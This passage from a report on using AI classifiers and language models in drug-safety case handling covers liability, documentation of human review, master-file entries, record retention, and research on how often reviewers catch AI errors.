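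The vendor in the four-company chain could therefore be liable to a patient as the manufacturer of the safety software, and the model provider as the manufacturer of a component. A drug company that builds a classifier for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, and a contractor that substantially modifies somebody else's model may become one. None of them can exclude their liability to the injured person by contract.

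The Directive also makes it easier to bring a claim about an opaque model. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A claimant might not have to explain why the model labelled the email "non-serious".

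Even so, patients will rarely win such a case. The woman in Porto could not claim that the software caused her jaundice, because she was already in hospital when the doctor wrote the email. A patient who fell ill two months later would have a better argument, but she would need to show that a timely report would probably have led to a warning before she took the tablet, and that her doctor would have acted on it. One report seldom has that effect. The vendor might also argue that the harm came from wrong information, since the Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, but a program that produces wrong information because of a defect is arguably different.

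The drug company cannot use the Directive to recover its losses from the vendor's mistake, because only natural persons can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury or damage to private property. The Directive does not cover a fine, a lost contract or the cost of rereading 6,000 cases, so the company has to rely on its contract with the vendor to recover these losses.

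Most such contracts indemnify the customer for some of its losses, usually up to a limit. Suppose the fault in the slow queue costs the company €2 million and its contractor's indemnity is limited to €1 million. The contractor can recover €200,000 from the vendor, the equivalent of a year's fees. The vendor recovers nothing from the model provider, whose model produced the wrong label, because the provider's standard terms exclude liability for the accuracy of its output. The company therefore pays €1 million, the contractor €800,000 and the vendor €200,000.

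Larger indemnities would shift more of the cost to the vendor, but they would not change who holds the regulatory duty. The authority will still ask the company why it submitted the report late, and the QPPV why the system did not detect the error. Compensation paid a year later also does not get the missing cases into EudraVigilance in time for anyone to notice a signal.

Contract terms that require action are more useful to a QPPV than terms that require payment. The contract could require the vendor to switch off the classifier for a given product within an hour of the QPPV's request, hand over the original emails and all labels within a day, and help the contractor find the affected cases. It could also require the contractor to keep enough trained people to reread the slow queue within a week.

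An indemnity can make it harder to find out what went wrong. A vendor that expects to pay for any fault it admits has a reason to blame the problem on unusual input, or to withhold the logs until it has consulted its lawyers. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report errors regardless of who was at fault, and state that reporting an error is not an admission of liability.

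## Recording that a person reviewed the output

A vendor's logs help the company only if the company can match them to a particular case. Suppose an inspector visits in 2033 and picks the Porto case, which arrived in March 2026. This time, assume a case processor reread the slow queue within a week and caught the classifier's error. The inspector wants to know who decided the case was serious, why they decided that, and why the company trusted its software. By then the case processor has left, the vendor has withdrawn that version of its model, and the company has a new QPPV.

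To answer her, the company needs a record of the decision about this case, a file on the software's approval, and a record of what the QPPV did to oversee the software. The company needs the case record to show that somebody read the email and corrected the classifier, and the approval file to show why it was using a classifier with that weakness.

The legal basis for recording a review is Article 12 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, which is general and does not mention software or reviewers. It requires a company to store all pharmacovigilance information in a way that allows accurate interpretation and verification. The company must be able to trace adverse reaction reports and decisions on safety concerns, including when and how it reached those decisions. Nobody can verify a seriousness label without the original email and some indication of where the label came from,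 so a company would struggle to defend a file that lacks them.

The Regulation is more specific about searches for signals, but only for the authorities. Article 24 requires EMA and the national authorities to keep an audit trail of their EudraVigilance queries and the results. A company that lets a language model write its database queries would benefit from following the same rule. Without such a record, it could not find out later whether a query had left out follow-up reports.

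### One seriousness decision, recorded badly and well

The classifier had labelled the Porto email "non-serious". The case processor changed the label, and the company submitted the report on time. A poor record of this good decision might read:

> Case 2026-04417. Seriousness: serious. AI-assisted. Reviewed and approved by user MSILVA, 5 March 2026, 10:42.

The inspector cannot tell whether Silva corrected the classifier or agreed with it, or whether Silva opened the email at all. The company also cannot count this case among the classifier's misses, so the next report to the QPPV will make the classifier look better than it is.

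An adequate record would contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Email in Portuguese, received 2 March 2026, stored unaltered |
| Model's proposal | "Non-serious", score 0.31, cut-off 0.40, classifier version 4.2 |
| What the reviewer saw | Portuguese original beside the machine translation; label visible from the start, score hidden |
| Decision | Changed to "serious" by M. Silva, case processor, 5 March, 10:42 |
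| Reason | "*Internada desde terça-feira* means in hospital since Tuesday. The translation only says 'kept in'." |
| Result | Moved to the fast queue, due 17 March, submitted 9 March |
| Follow-up | Translation error reported to the tool's owner, error log no. 212 |

Software can fill in most of this automatically. Silva has to write the reason and report the translation error, which might take a minute.

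A company can easily forget to record what the reviewer saw. If the screen had displayed only the translation, Silva might reasonably have accepted the label, and whoever designed the screen would be at fault. If the tool also displayed an explanation, the company should save it exactly as it appeared, because a language model may give a different one if asked again. CIOMS notes that keeping the human decision with the AI output and its explanation can help a company comply with regulations.

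CIOMS also wants staff to disclose which data AI helped to produce. A signal assessor may give less weight to a software-generated narrative than to the doctor's own words. Unmarked AI output can also end up in the reference data for a later model. If the company trains version 5 on the classifier's old labels as if they were human judgements, the new version will learn the old one's mistakes.

Most reviews end in agreement, so requiring a written reason for each would waste time. If staff at the invented company reread all 73,000 cases in the slow queue, spending 30 seconds on a reason for each agreement would add about 600 hours of work a year, and many would soon paste in the same sentence. The company could instead ask for one fact that a reviewer can get only by reading the report, such as where the patient received treatment. An inspector can then check the reviewer's answer, such as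 "at home" or "not stated", against the email.

### What a click on "approve" proves

A click proves that somebody using Silva's account pressed a button at 10:42. It is evidence of presence, and it looks the same whether the person read the email carefully or was clearing a backlog before lunch. Other data reveal more about judgement. Suppose two reviewers each reread 1,800 cases from the slow queue in three months, and the company adds 30 cases that it knows have the wrong label:

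| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases marked as reviewed | 100% | 100% |
| Labels changed, not counting planted cases | 23 | 1 |
| Median time per case | 70 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Planted errors found | 27 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The override rate is the share of the model's proposals that a reviewer changes. About one in 73 cases in this queue is actually serious, so each reviewer should have come across about 25 in 1,800 cases. Reviewer B changed one label, which is far too few to be explained by chance. The company can judge this only because it has an independent estimate of the classifier's errors. With a much better classifier, one change in 1,800 might be right. A normal override rate does not prove good judgement, since a reviewer could change the wrong 25 labels. A second person should therefore reread some of the changed cases and some of the unchanged ones.

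The time spent on each case is stronger evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Reading a 250-word email takes about a minute, so a reviewer who spends six seconds on one can't have read it all. A reviewer who spends seventy seconds may have read it carefully or taken a short phone call. The log should also identify batch approvals, such as 40 cases accepted with one click.

Planting errors for reviewers to find comes closest to testing their judgement directly. CIOMS suggests injecting simulated false positives in a training environment. For the slow queue, the company needs to plant the opposite error, a serious case labelled "non-serious". It can also plant such cases in live work, which is more realistic, but it must ensure that no invented case reaches EudraVigilance.

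Reviewer A found 27 of the 30 planted errors (90%), but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The planted cases also more than doubled the number of errors in the queue. CIOMS notes that people miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones, so Reviewer A may do somewhat worse in an ordinary month without planted errors.

These figures are also data about employees. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in technical systems that monitor staff performance. If managers use the figures to rank people, reviewers will learn to leave each case open for a minute before clicking. The figures are more useful for finding faults in the process. If every reviewer averages six seconds per case, they probably have too many cases, and more training will not help.

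### The file on the software

The version number in the case record should lead to a file on the classifier. Its first page can be short:

> The head of case intake approved version 4.2, with a cut-off of 0.40, on 12 January 2026, on the condition that staff reread the slow queue within seven days. The version found 1,428 of 1,500 serious test cases (95.2%). Only 60 of these cases were in Portuguese.

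For the Porto case, the sentence about Portuguese matters most because it shows that the company knew about a weakness and had a check to compensate for it.

CIOMS expects the documents supporting this page to include the risk assessment, the test plan and results, the planned human checks with criteria for increasing or reducing them, the plan for reassessment, and the business continuity plan. It also recommends documenting the source code, model architecture, training and test data, and performance of every version in use. Developers don't need to record each experiment, but they should document any result that affects how the company tests or uses the system. For example, if the team rejected a cut-off of 0.30 because of the false alarms, the file should include that comparison.

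A company that rents a language model usually cannot obtain its source code or training data. It can keep the version name, the instructions, the settings, and its own test cases with the model's answers. It should also save the original output for every case, because it cannot rerun a version the provider has withdrawn.

CIOMS offers its governance grid as a template for organising all this. Besides the row on governance and accountability shown earlier, it has six others: a risk-based approach, human oversight, validity and robustness, transparency, data privacy, and fairness and equity. Each row covers the same five phases, and each of the 35 cells holds either a short account of what the company did or a pointer to the evidence, such as a procedure, a log or the name of an accountable person. The row on human oversight might look like this for the classifier:

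| Phase | What CIOMS suggests | What the company might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting requirements | Consider how people will oversee the system | Options compared: reread all cases, a sample or none |
| Development | Define the strategy and plan staff training | Number of the review procedure, training plan |
| Approval before use | Fine-tune the strategy and train staff | Training records of 12 reviewers |
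| Early use | Put it into practice, with intensive or targeted checks | Log of all cases reread from January to March |
| Routine use | Carry out routine checks and adjust them | Monthly samples of 500 and their results |

The grid works well as an index because an empty cell shows a gap. CIOMS suggests putting the grid under version control so that an inspector could see what it contained in March 2026.

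The completed examples in the CIOMS report are less convincing. For the test of GPT-4 on case intake, the entry on human oversight states that checking 100% of the output ensures its robustness, but it does not give the share of errors that the checkers caught, which an inspector would need to know. The examples also give one description per principle and mark the phases it applies to, so a company that copied this format could lose track of when each check happened. CIOMS points out, however, that these projects began before its guidance existed.

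The grid has no place for decisions about single cases or for the QPPV. To include the QPPV, a company can add a row for what the QPPV received, asked and ordered in each phase.

### What goes into the master file

CIOMS considers the master file the appropriate place to declare AI. A summary that points to the detailed records is enough. Besides the details of the QPPV, the company's structure and sites, and a description of subcontracted activities, the file must cover the following:

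| Part of the master file | Required content | Useful entry for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | Location, function, who operates them, fitness for purpose | Version, cut-off, operator, link to the approval file |
| Processes | How the company handles data, processes cases, monitors benefits and risks, manages risks, writes periodic reports and communicates safety concerns | The point at which the classifier sorts cases, and who rereads them |
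| Quality system | Staff training, instructions for critical processes, location of records, monitoring of performance | Reviewers' training, location of the review logs |
| Annex | Lists of products, procedures, subcontracts, the QPPV's delegated tasks, audits and any performance indicators; a logbook | Share of serious cases missed, audits of the vendor |

The logbook records changes to the file over the past five years, with the date, the person responsible and, where appropriate, the reason. An authority can ask for a copy at regular intervals. If the main part of the file states the cut-off, anyone who changes it has to record the change in the logbook, but if the file mentions only "automated triage", the company can change the cut-off every month without recording it there.

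Changes to the annex do not have to be recorded in the logbook, so a company could stop measuring the share of serious cases missed and delete that indicator from the annex without making a logbook entry. But the annex is version-controlled, so an inspector who compares old versions would notice the deletion.

The master file must also document any major or critical deviation from the company's procedures, including its impact and how the company is dealing with it, until the company has resolved it. The requirement covered every deviation until 12 February 2026, when the European Commission's amendments narrowed it to spare companies unnecessary paperwork. The Commission did not define "major" or "critical", but a company could sensibly adopt the scale inspectors already use to grade their findings as critical, major or minor.

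One misjudged email that a reviewer corrects in time would probably be a minor fault. If reviewers skipped the slow queue for two months while the classifier hid 150 serious cases, the fault would be at least major. A company may be tempted to grade such a fault as minor because the master file is the first document an inspector reads. It should therefore record its reasons and have someone outside the department that caused the fault confirm the grade.

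After the vendor repairs the software, the company still has to reread the affected cases, submit the late reports and check that the repair works before the deviation is resolved. It can then remove the entry from the current master file, but it should keep the full account in its quality records so that the inspector in 2033 can find out why 150 reports were late.

### How long to keep the records

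Article 12 sets two minimum periods, which other EU or national laws may extend:

- The company must keep the contents of the master file for at least five years after it formally ends the pharmacovigilance system described there.
- It must keep data and documents relating to a particular medicine for as long as the authorisation lasts, and for at least ten years afterwards.

These periods can end many years apart. Suppose the company moves all its products to a new pharmacovigilance system in 2030, and the tablet's authorisation ends in 2041. The company must keep the Porto case until at least 2051 but could discard the description of the old system in 2035. If it did, an inspector in 2045 would find a record that Silva had corrected version 4.2 of a classifier, but no explanation of what version 4.2 was.

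The Regulation does not settle whether the ten-year rule covers the approval file. It arguably does, because the file relates to every medicine whose reports the classifier sorted. The safest course is to keep the file for as long as any case record that refers to it is kept.

The records also have to remain readable. Vendors often store review logs in their own databases, in a format that only their software can open, and the company may lose access when the contract ends. It should therefore export the logs regularly and test whether it can find a specific case in the export.

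### The QPPV's own record

EMA and HMA's 2012 consultation draft of GVP Module II, the chapter on the master file, lists changes that the company should promptly report to the QPPV, including corrective actions, managed deviations, and changes that affect the system's capacity, functioning or compliance. The draft calls for the QPPV's written acceptance only when a product joins the system or when the QPPV takes over responsibility for a system, not when the company introduces new software.

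A new QPPV who signs for a system also takes over its classifiers. Before signing, the QPPV should ask for a list of the AI tools in use, their known weaknesses and any unresolved faults, and attach it to the acceptance as a record of what they inherited.

After that, a simple log is enough. In the Porto example, it might contain these entries:

- **3 April:** Received the March report. The sample of 500 contained 14 serious cases; the company acts at 12. Asked for the results by language.
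- **8 April:** Nine of the 14 were Portuguese emails. Ordered manual sorting of all Portuguese emails from today.
- **20 May:** New translation version found the hospital admission in 97 of 100 old Portuguese cases. Lifted the order, with full rereading until the end of August.

Many companies would record the same events in minutes as "The QPPV noted the report", which is equivalent to clicking "approve". Not every report calls for an order, but a QPPV who decides to do nothing can explain why in one sentence. If the log contains no questions for two years, an inspector may doubt that the QPPV read the reports.

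The log should include requests that the company refused. For example, if the head of IT refused to lower the cut-off, the entry should give both sides' reasons and name the senior manager who made the final decision. Such an entry may embarrass the company, but it is good evidence of who had authority over the system.

These records belong to the company, and a QPPV who leaves will normally lose access to them. Taking copies home could breach confidentiality and data protection rules. The QPPV's contract should therefore guarantee access to the log and the related reports if an authority or a court later asks about their time in the role.

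### A US warning letter about AI agents

In April 2026, trade publications reported that the FDA had reprimanded a drug manufacturer in a warning letter for relying on AI. Outsourced Pharma (2026) said this was the first FDA warning letter with a section on the misuse of AI, and that the FDA treated the misuse as a separate deficiency.

The FDA letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026) concerns a maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. Inspectors had found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The firm told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also distributed the products without validating its manufacturing process. It replied that it had not known validation was required because the requirement had never appeared in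 the AI agent's output.

The passage on AI has its own heading, but it is not one of the letter's three numbered manufacturing violations. It follows the violation about the firm's quality unit, the staff who must approve procedures and specifications. The FDA based the passage on an existing rule about that unit. Calling it a "separate deficiency" therefore goes a little too far. The FDA did not object to AI itself. If the firm resumes production, it may use AI for this work again, provided an authorised person from the quality unit reviews and clears the output. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, Eglovitch (2026) quoted an attorney who also thought the letter did not mean the agency was against AI.

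The letter has no legal force in the EU. It concerns manufacturing documents that nobody had properly reviewed, rather than pharmacovigilance decisions on individual cases. It also does not specify how a firm should prove that a review took place, or whether a signature is enough.

It does show that a regulator can apply an old duty to AI without waiting for new legislation. An EU inspector could apply the Implementing Regulation in the same way. The closest parallel would be a pharmacovigilance department that lets a language model draft its triage procedure. If the draft leaves out the 15-day limit for serious cases from outside the EU and nobody notices, every case processor who follows the procedure will make the same mistake. The company could not defend itself by saying that the limit was missing from the model's output.

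## How many AI errors human reviewers catch

The QPPV can use a review log to confirm that Silva opened and read the Porto email, but not to find out how often people in Silva's job notice the software's errors. Companies count on human review to stop the errors that a classifier or language model makes. If reviewers miss most of them, a QPPV who points to the review is relying on a safeguard that hardly works.

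Researchers have tested how well people catch AI errors mainly on doctors. In most experiments that report a rate, people given wrong AI output still gave the right answer between a fifth and two-thirds of the time.

### Experiments with doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, explains that people may follow bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In pharmacovigilance, a coder may follow bad advice by confirming a wrong MedDRA term, and a case processor may overlook a problem by leaving a hospital admission in the slow queue because it is labelled "non-serious".

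The best-known experiment did not use a language model. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

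| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers rated 63% of normal scans as unremarkable both with and without false AI alarms. For inexperienced readers, false alarms reduced that share from 63% to 23%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

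People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but for half the doctors the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six. Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

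The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the three with errors was about 28 points. Because the researchers assigned the doctors at random, the planted errors very probably caused the loss.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects reviewers from its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But on the 48 occasions when the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times.

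Most physicians who gave up a correct answer believed that a source supported the model's wrong one. Physicians kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one citation backed the wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so other features of the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, an assessor who receives a causality suggestion with three PubMed articles attached is in a position much like that of these physicians.

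Checking a draft is closer to what many case processors do all day. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-written draft replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). They sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they found the drafts trustworthy.

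Some studies report much lower figures, often because they measure something other than the share of AI errors that reviewers accept. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), but the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right. If an AI system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and reviewers accept 70 of those errors, the company could report either 7% of cases or 70% of errors, and a QPPV needs the second figure.

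Evidence from routine care is also less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which some doctors had help from a chatbot. The researchers could not tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that those who had it did not simply copy its output. However, the comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

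### Few studies of safety reviewers

Experiments on pharmacovigilance reviewers are scarce. The closest study took place in hospitals in Boston. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, asked reviewers to decide from the medical notes of 160 cancer patients whether each had developed a skin reaction to immunotherapy. Two reviewers worked unaided. Two others saw a yes-or-no answer from a system based on GPT-4o, with the passages that supported it. A specialist's own reading of the notes served as the reference:

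| | Unaided pair | Pair with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions found | 79% | 91% |
| Patients without a reaction correctly cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Cases on which the two reviewers agreed | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Time per patient, as estimated by the reviewers | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

In an earlier test on 100 patients, the AI system alone found 82% of the reactions. The assisted reviewers therefore probably found some that the system had missed, which is good evidence that human review can help. But each group had only two people, so the assisted pair may simply have been better at the task.

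The higher agreement is also ambiguous, because two reviewers who see the same suggestion will agree more often whether it is right or wrong. Lu and colleagues did not report how often their reviewers accepted a wrong answer from the system, which is the figure a QPPV would most want.

FDA scientists Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* that good benchmark results are not enough, and that someone also has to evaluate how AI output affects reviewers' decisions in their workflow. They cite a study in which human adjudicators fully agreed on a yes-or-no judgement about causality in only about 61% of cases. Before a company can measure how many of the AI's causality errors its staff catch, it therefore has to establish which answers are errors. This is easier for seriousness labels, because the company can check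 whether a patient was in hospital.

### Why people miss rare errors

The experiments with planted errors all had much higher error rates than a working system should have. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, 3 of 6 written cases and 4 of 18 drafts. By comparison, about one label in 73 is wrong in the invented company's slow queue.

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) first measured it by having people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

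The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, among practising radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*.

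People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for case reports because a particular kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general. A reviewer may see a wrong label every 73 cases, but a birth defect labelled "non-serious" perhaps once a year.

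Researchers disagree about what causes these misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Some misses also happen because people answer "nothing there" too quickly, and they notice the mistake if given a chance to correct it. A review screen that lets Silva reopen the previous case would therefore be an inexpensive improvement.

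These experiments used images, and reading emails is a different task, so the percentages can't be applied directly to case reports. But a similar effect is likely, because a reviewer who has read 72 correctly labelled emails since the last wrong one has learned that close reading rarely finds an error.

A better classifier makes the reviewer's job harder in this respect. Suppose the company buys one that catches 99% of serious cases instead of 95%, with no more false alarms. Suppose also that staff reread the entire slow queue, at ten minutes per case, and that their catch rate falls from 70% to 50% because errors have become so rare:

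| | Classifier catches 95% | Classifier catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the slow queue | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong labels that reviewers find | 700 | 100 |
| Wrong labels that remain | 300 | 100 |
| Reading time per error found | 17 hours | 120 hours |

Patients are better off with the new classifier because fewer serious cases stay in the wrong queue. But the review has become a weaker and much more expensive safeguard. If an update later drops the classifier back to 95%, reviewers who have stopped expecting errors may at first catch only half, leaving 500 uncaught instead of 300.

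### What a 5% sample finds

Few companies would reread the whole queue. Suppose the invented company instead rereads a random 5% of the 73,000 cases that its classifier marks non-serious each year. These 3,650 cases should include about 50 of the 1,000 wrong labels. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors finds 35 of them, or 3.5% of the total, and the other 965 remain uncorrected.

Reviewing a random sample measures errors but removes very few of them. The measurement is correct only if the company knows what share of errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers find 35 errors in a twentieth of the queue, the total appears to be 700, but dividing by their catch rate of 0.7 gives the true figure of 1,000. A company that assumes its reviewers catch every error would tell the QPPV that the classifier catches more than 96% of serious cases, when it catches 95%.

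Reviewers who miss errors also delay the discovery of a fault. Under the rule of investigating when a monthly sample contains 12 or more serious cases, the chance of detecting the classifier's decline within a month was about 70% if reviewers find every error, but only about 24% if they find 70% of the errors.

A sample without errors can also be misleading. If 1% of the labels are wrong, there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that 300 randomly chosen cases contain no wrong label. Finding no errors in 300 cases is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is not much above 1%, but it does not rule out a rate of 1%, which in this queue would mean 730 serious cases.

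That calculation again assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 70%, the company could reread 300 cases, find nothing wrong, and still have an error rate of about 1.4%. That is roughly 1,000 serious cases, enough to account for all the errors in the original example.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that provide for human oversight of algorithms in public administration. He argued from evidence of this kind that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it in the right cases.

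Green thought policies requiring human oversight could be harmful as well as ineffective. They can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it could not otherwise have defended. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

This could happen in a drug company. Suppose a test shows that a classifier misses half the serious cases for one medicine. A committee would probably reject the classifier if it worked without human review. The project team writes in the risk assessment that staff review the output, and the committee approves the classifier, although nobody knows whether the staff catch 90% of the errors or 30%. The QPPV's name in the master file makes the arrangement look even safer.

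One reply is that a company can design human review and measure how well it works. The rate at which reviewers miss AI errors varies. Very experienced readers of brain scans resisted false alarms, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study nearly always resisted wrong answers that seemed to lack support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A company has some control over all three.

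Green's proposal is similar to this reply. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. He also wanted the public to have a say in the decision, but the public has no comparable say when a company chooses software for its safety department.

The reply is convincing only where a company has measured how many errors its reviewers catch. A QPPV could insist that the risk assessment use that measured catch rate, or zero if nobody has measured it. If reviewers catch a third of wrong labels, as the doctors did with flawed drafts, rereading the whole queue would still leave about 670 of the 1,000 errors. The committee would then have to decide whether to accept that number.

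### Planted errors

The company can plant errors to measure what share of them reviewers catch, and doing so may also raise that share. Airport security services have tested screeners this way for years. Software projects the image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take extra training.

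Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether probe trials improve detection of real targets. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, one in ten of which contained a T. Adding 50 screens, all or half of which contained a T, helped the students find more of the original Ts without causing more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people and a harder display, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, a worthwhile gain, but people still missed about a quarter of the targets.

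The improvement did not spread to other targets. When people had to look for both T and O, and all the extra screens showed a T, they became no better at finding an O. A company that plants only cases of hospital admission may therefore train its reviewers to notice hospital admissions but not birth defects or lasting disability. It should vary the planted cases and include kinds that reviewers rarely see.

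Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A false alarm in radiology may lead to a biopsy, but one in the slow queue takes a colleague about 20 minutes to deal with, so a company can tolerate quite a few.

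### A second reader who decides independently

If two people each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 9% of errors will get past both. In practice, people tend to miss the same errors. If the machine translation of the Porto email omits the hospital admission, two reviewers who read only the translation will both accept the label. Becker and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on double reading as mixed, with one study finding that it reduced the low-prevalence effect and another finding no reduction.

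Drug-safety researchers already use double reading when they need a reliable reference. For *PVLens* (2025), a tool that extracts side effects from US product information, two reviewers independently checked the output for each of 97 products, and a senior expert resolved their disagreements. The review took about 57 hours, not counting the expert's time. Reading the invented company's 5% sample twice would take about 1,200 hours a year instead of 600.

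A second reader adds most if they see neither the AI's label nor the first reader's decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites studies in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and an AI system assess each case separately before the system compared their assessments. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources alone, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

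The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also decided first, but still gave up about a third of their right answers when they saw that the model disagreed. A company can avoid this by not asking the reviewer to reconsider. Instead, the software records the reviewer's blind decision, compares it with the model's label, and sends any disagreement to another person.

### Targeted samples and a second model

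A company can find many more errors by rereading the cases where they are most likely. Suppose the tenth of the slow queue with scores closest to the cut-off contains 600 of the 1,000 wrong labels. The following table compares rereading these cases with rereading the random sample, again with a catch rate of 70%:

| | Random 5% | Tenth nearest the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reread | 3,650 | 7,300 |
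| Wrong labels among them | 50 | 600 |
| Wrong labels found | 35 | 420 |
| Hours, at ten minutes per case | About 600 | About 1,200 |

The targeted sample takes twice the work but finds 12 times as many errors. About one label in 12 is wrong in this group, so reviewers may also be more alert. The Porto email, which scored 0.31 against a cut-off of 0.40, might well be in this group. But an email that scored 0.02 because the classifier's training data lacked a certain phrase would not be, and the company still needs the random sample to estimate how many such emails there are.

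A second model can read the entire queue, and its attention does not fade when errors are rare. But it may have learned the same blind spots as the first model, or it may just repeat the first model's answer. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), researchers gave AI agents false findings about medical images, and the agents' response depended on who had supposedly supplied the findings. The company should therefore send the second model only the original email, without the first model's label or score.

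Suppose the second model disagrees with the first on 3,000 cases, and 700 of these labels really are wrong. Almost one in four of the labels people check would then be wrong, and they should catch errors much more reliably at that rate than at one in 73. They could still miss many, since roughly the same share of the AI-written replies to patients contained errors, and doctors missed most of those. The remaining 70,000 cases would still include 300 serious ones. A random sample of 500 would contain about two, too few to show whether the second model is getting worse, so the company would have to plant errors to test that model too.

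## Whether a person can answer for reasoning nobody can inspect

Sampling, planted errors and a second model can show how often a classifier is wrong, but not why it scored the Porto email 0.31. Accountability includes having to explain a result, so a QPPV who knows only the error rate may seem unable to give a proper account. Philosophers, regulators and drug-safety researchers disagree about whether this matters.

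Suppose the invented company replaces its list of statistical alerts with a language model in January. The old list contained every drug–reaction combination with a ratio of 2 or more, about 600 a month, and most were false alarms. The model reads the reports on 2,000 combinations a month, ranks the combinations by how likely each is to be a real signal, and explains each ranking in one sentence. Assessors review the top 100.

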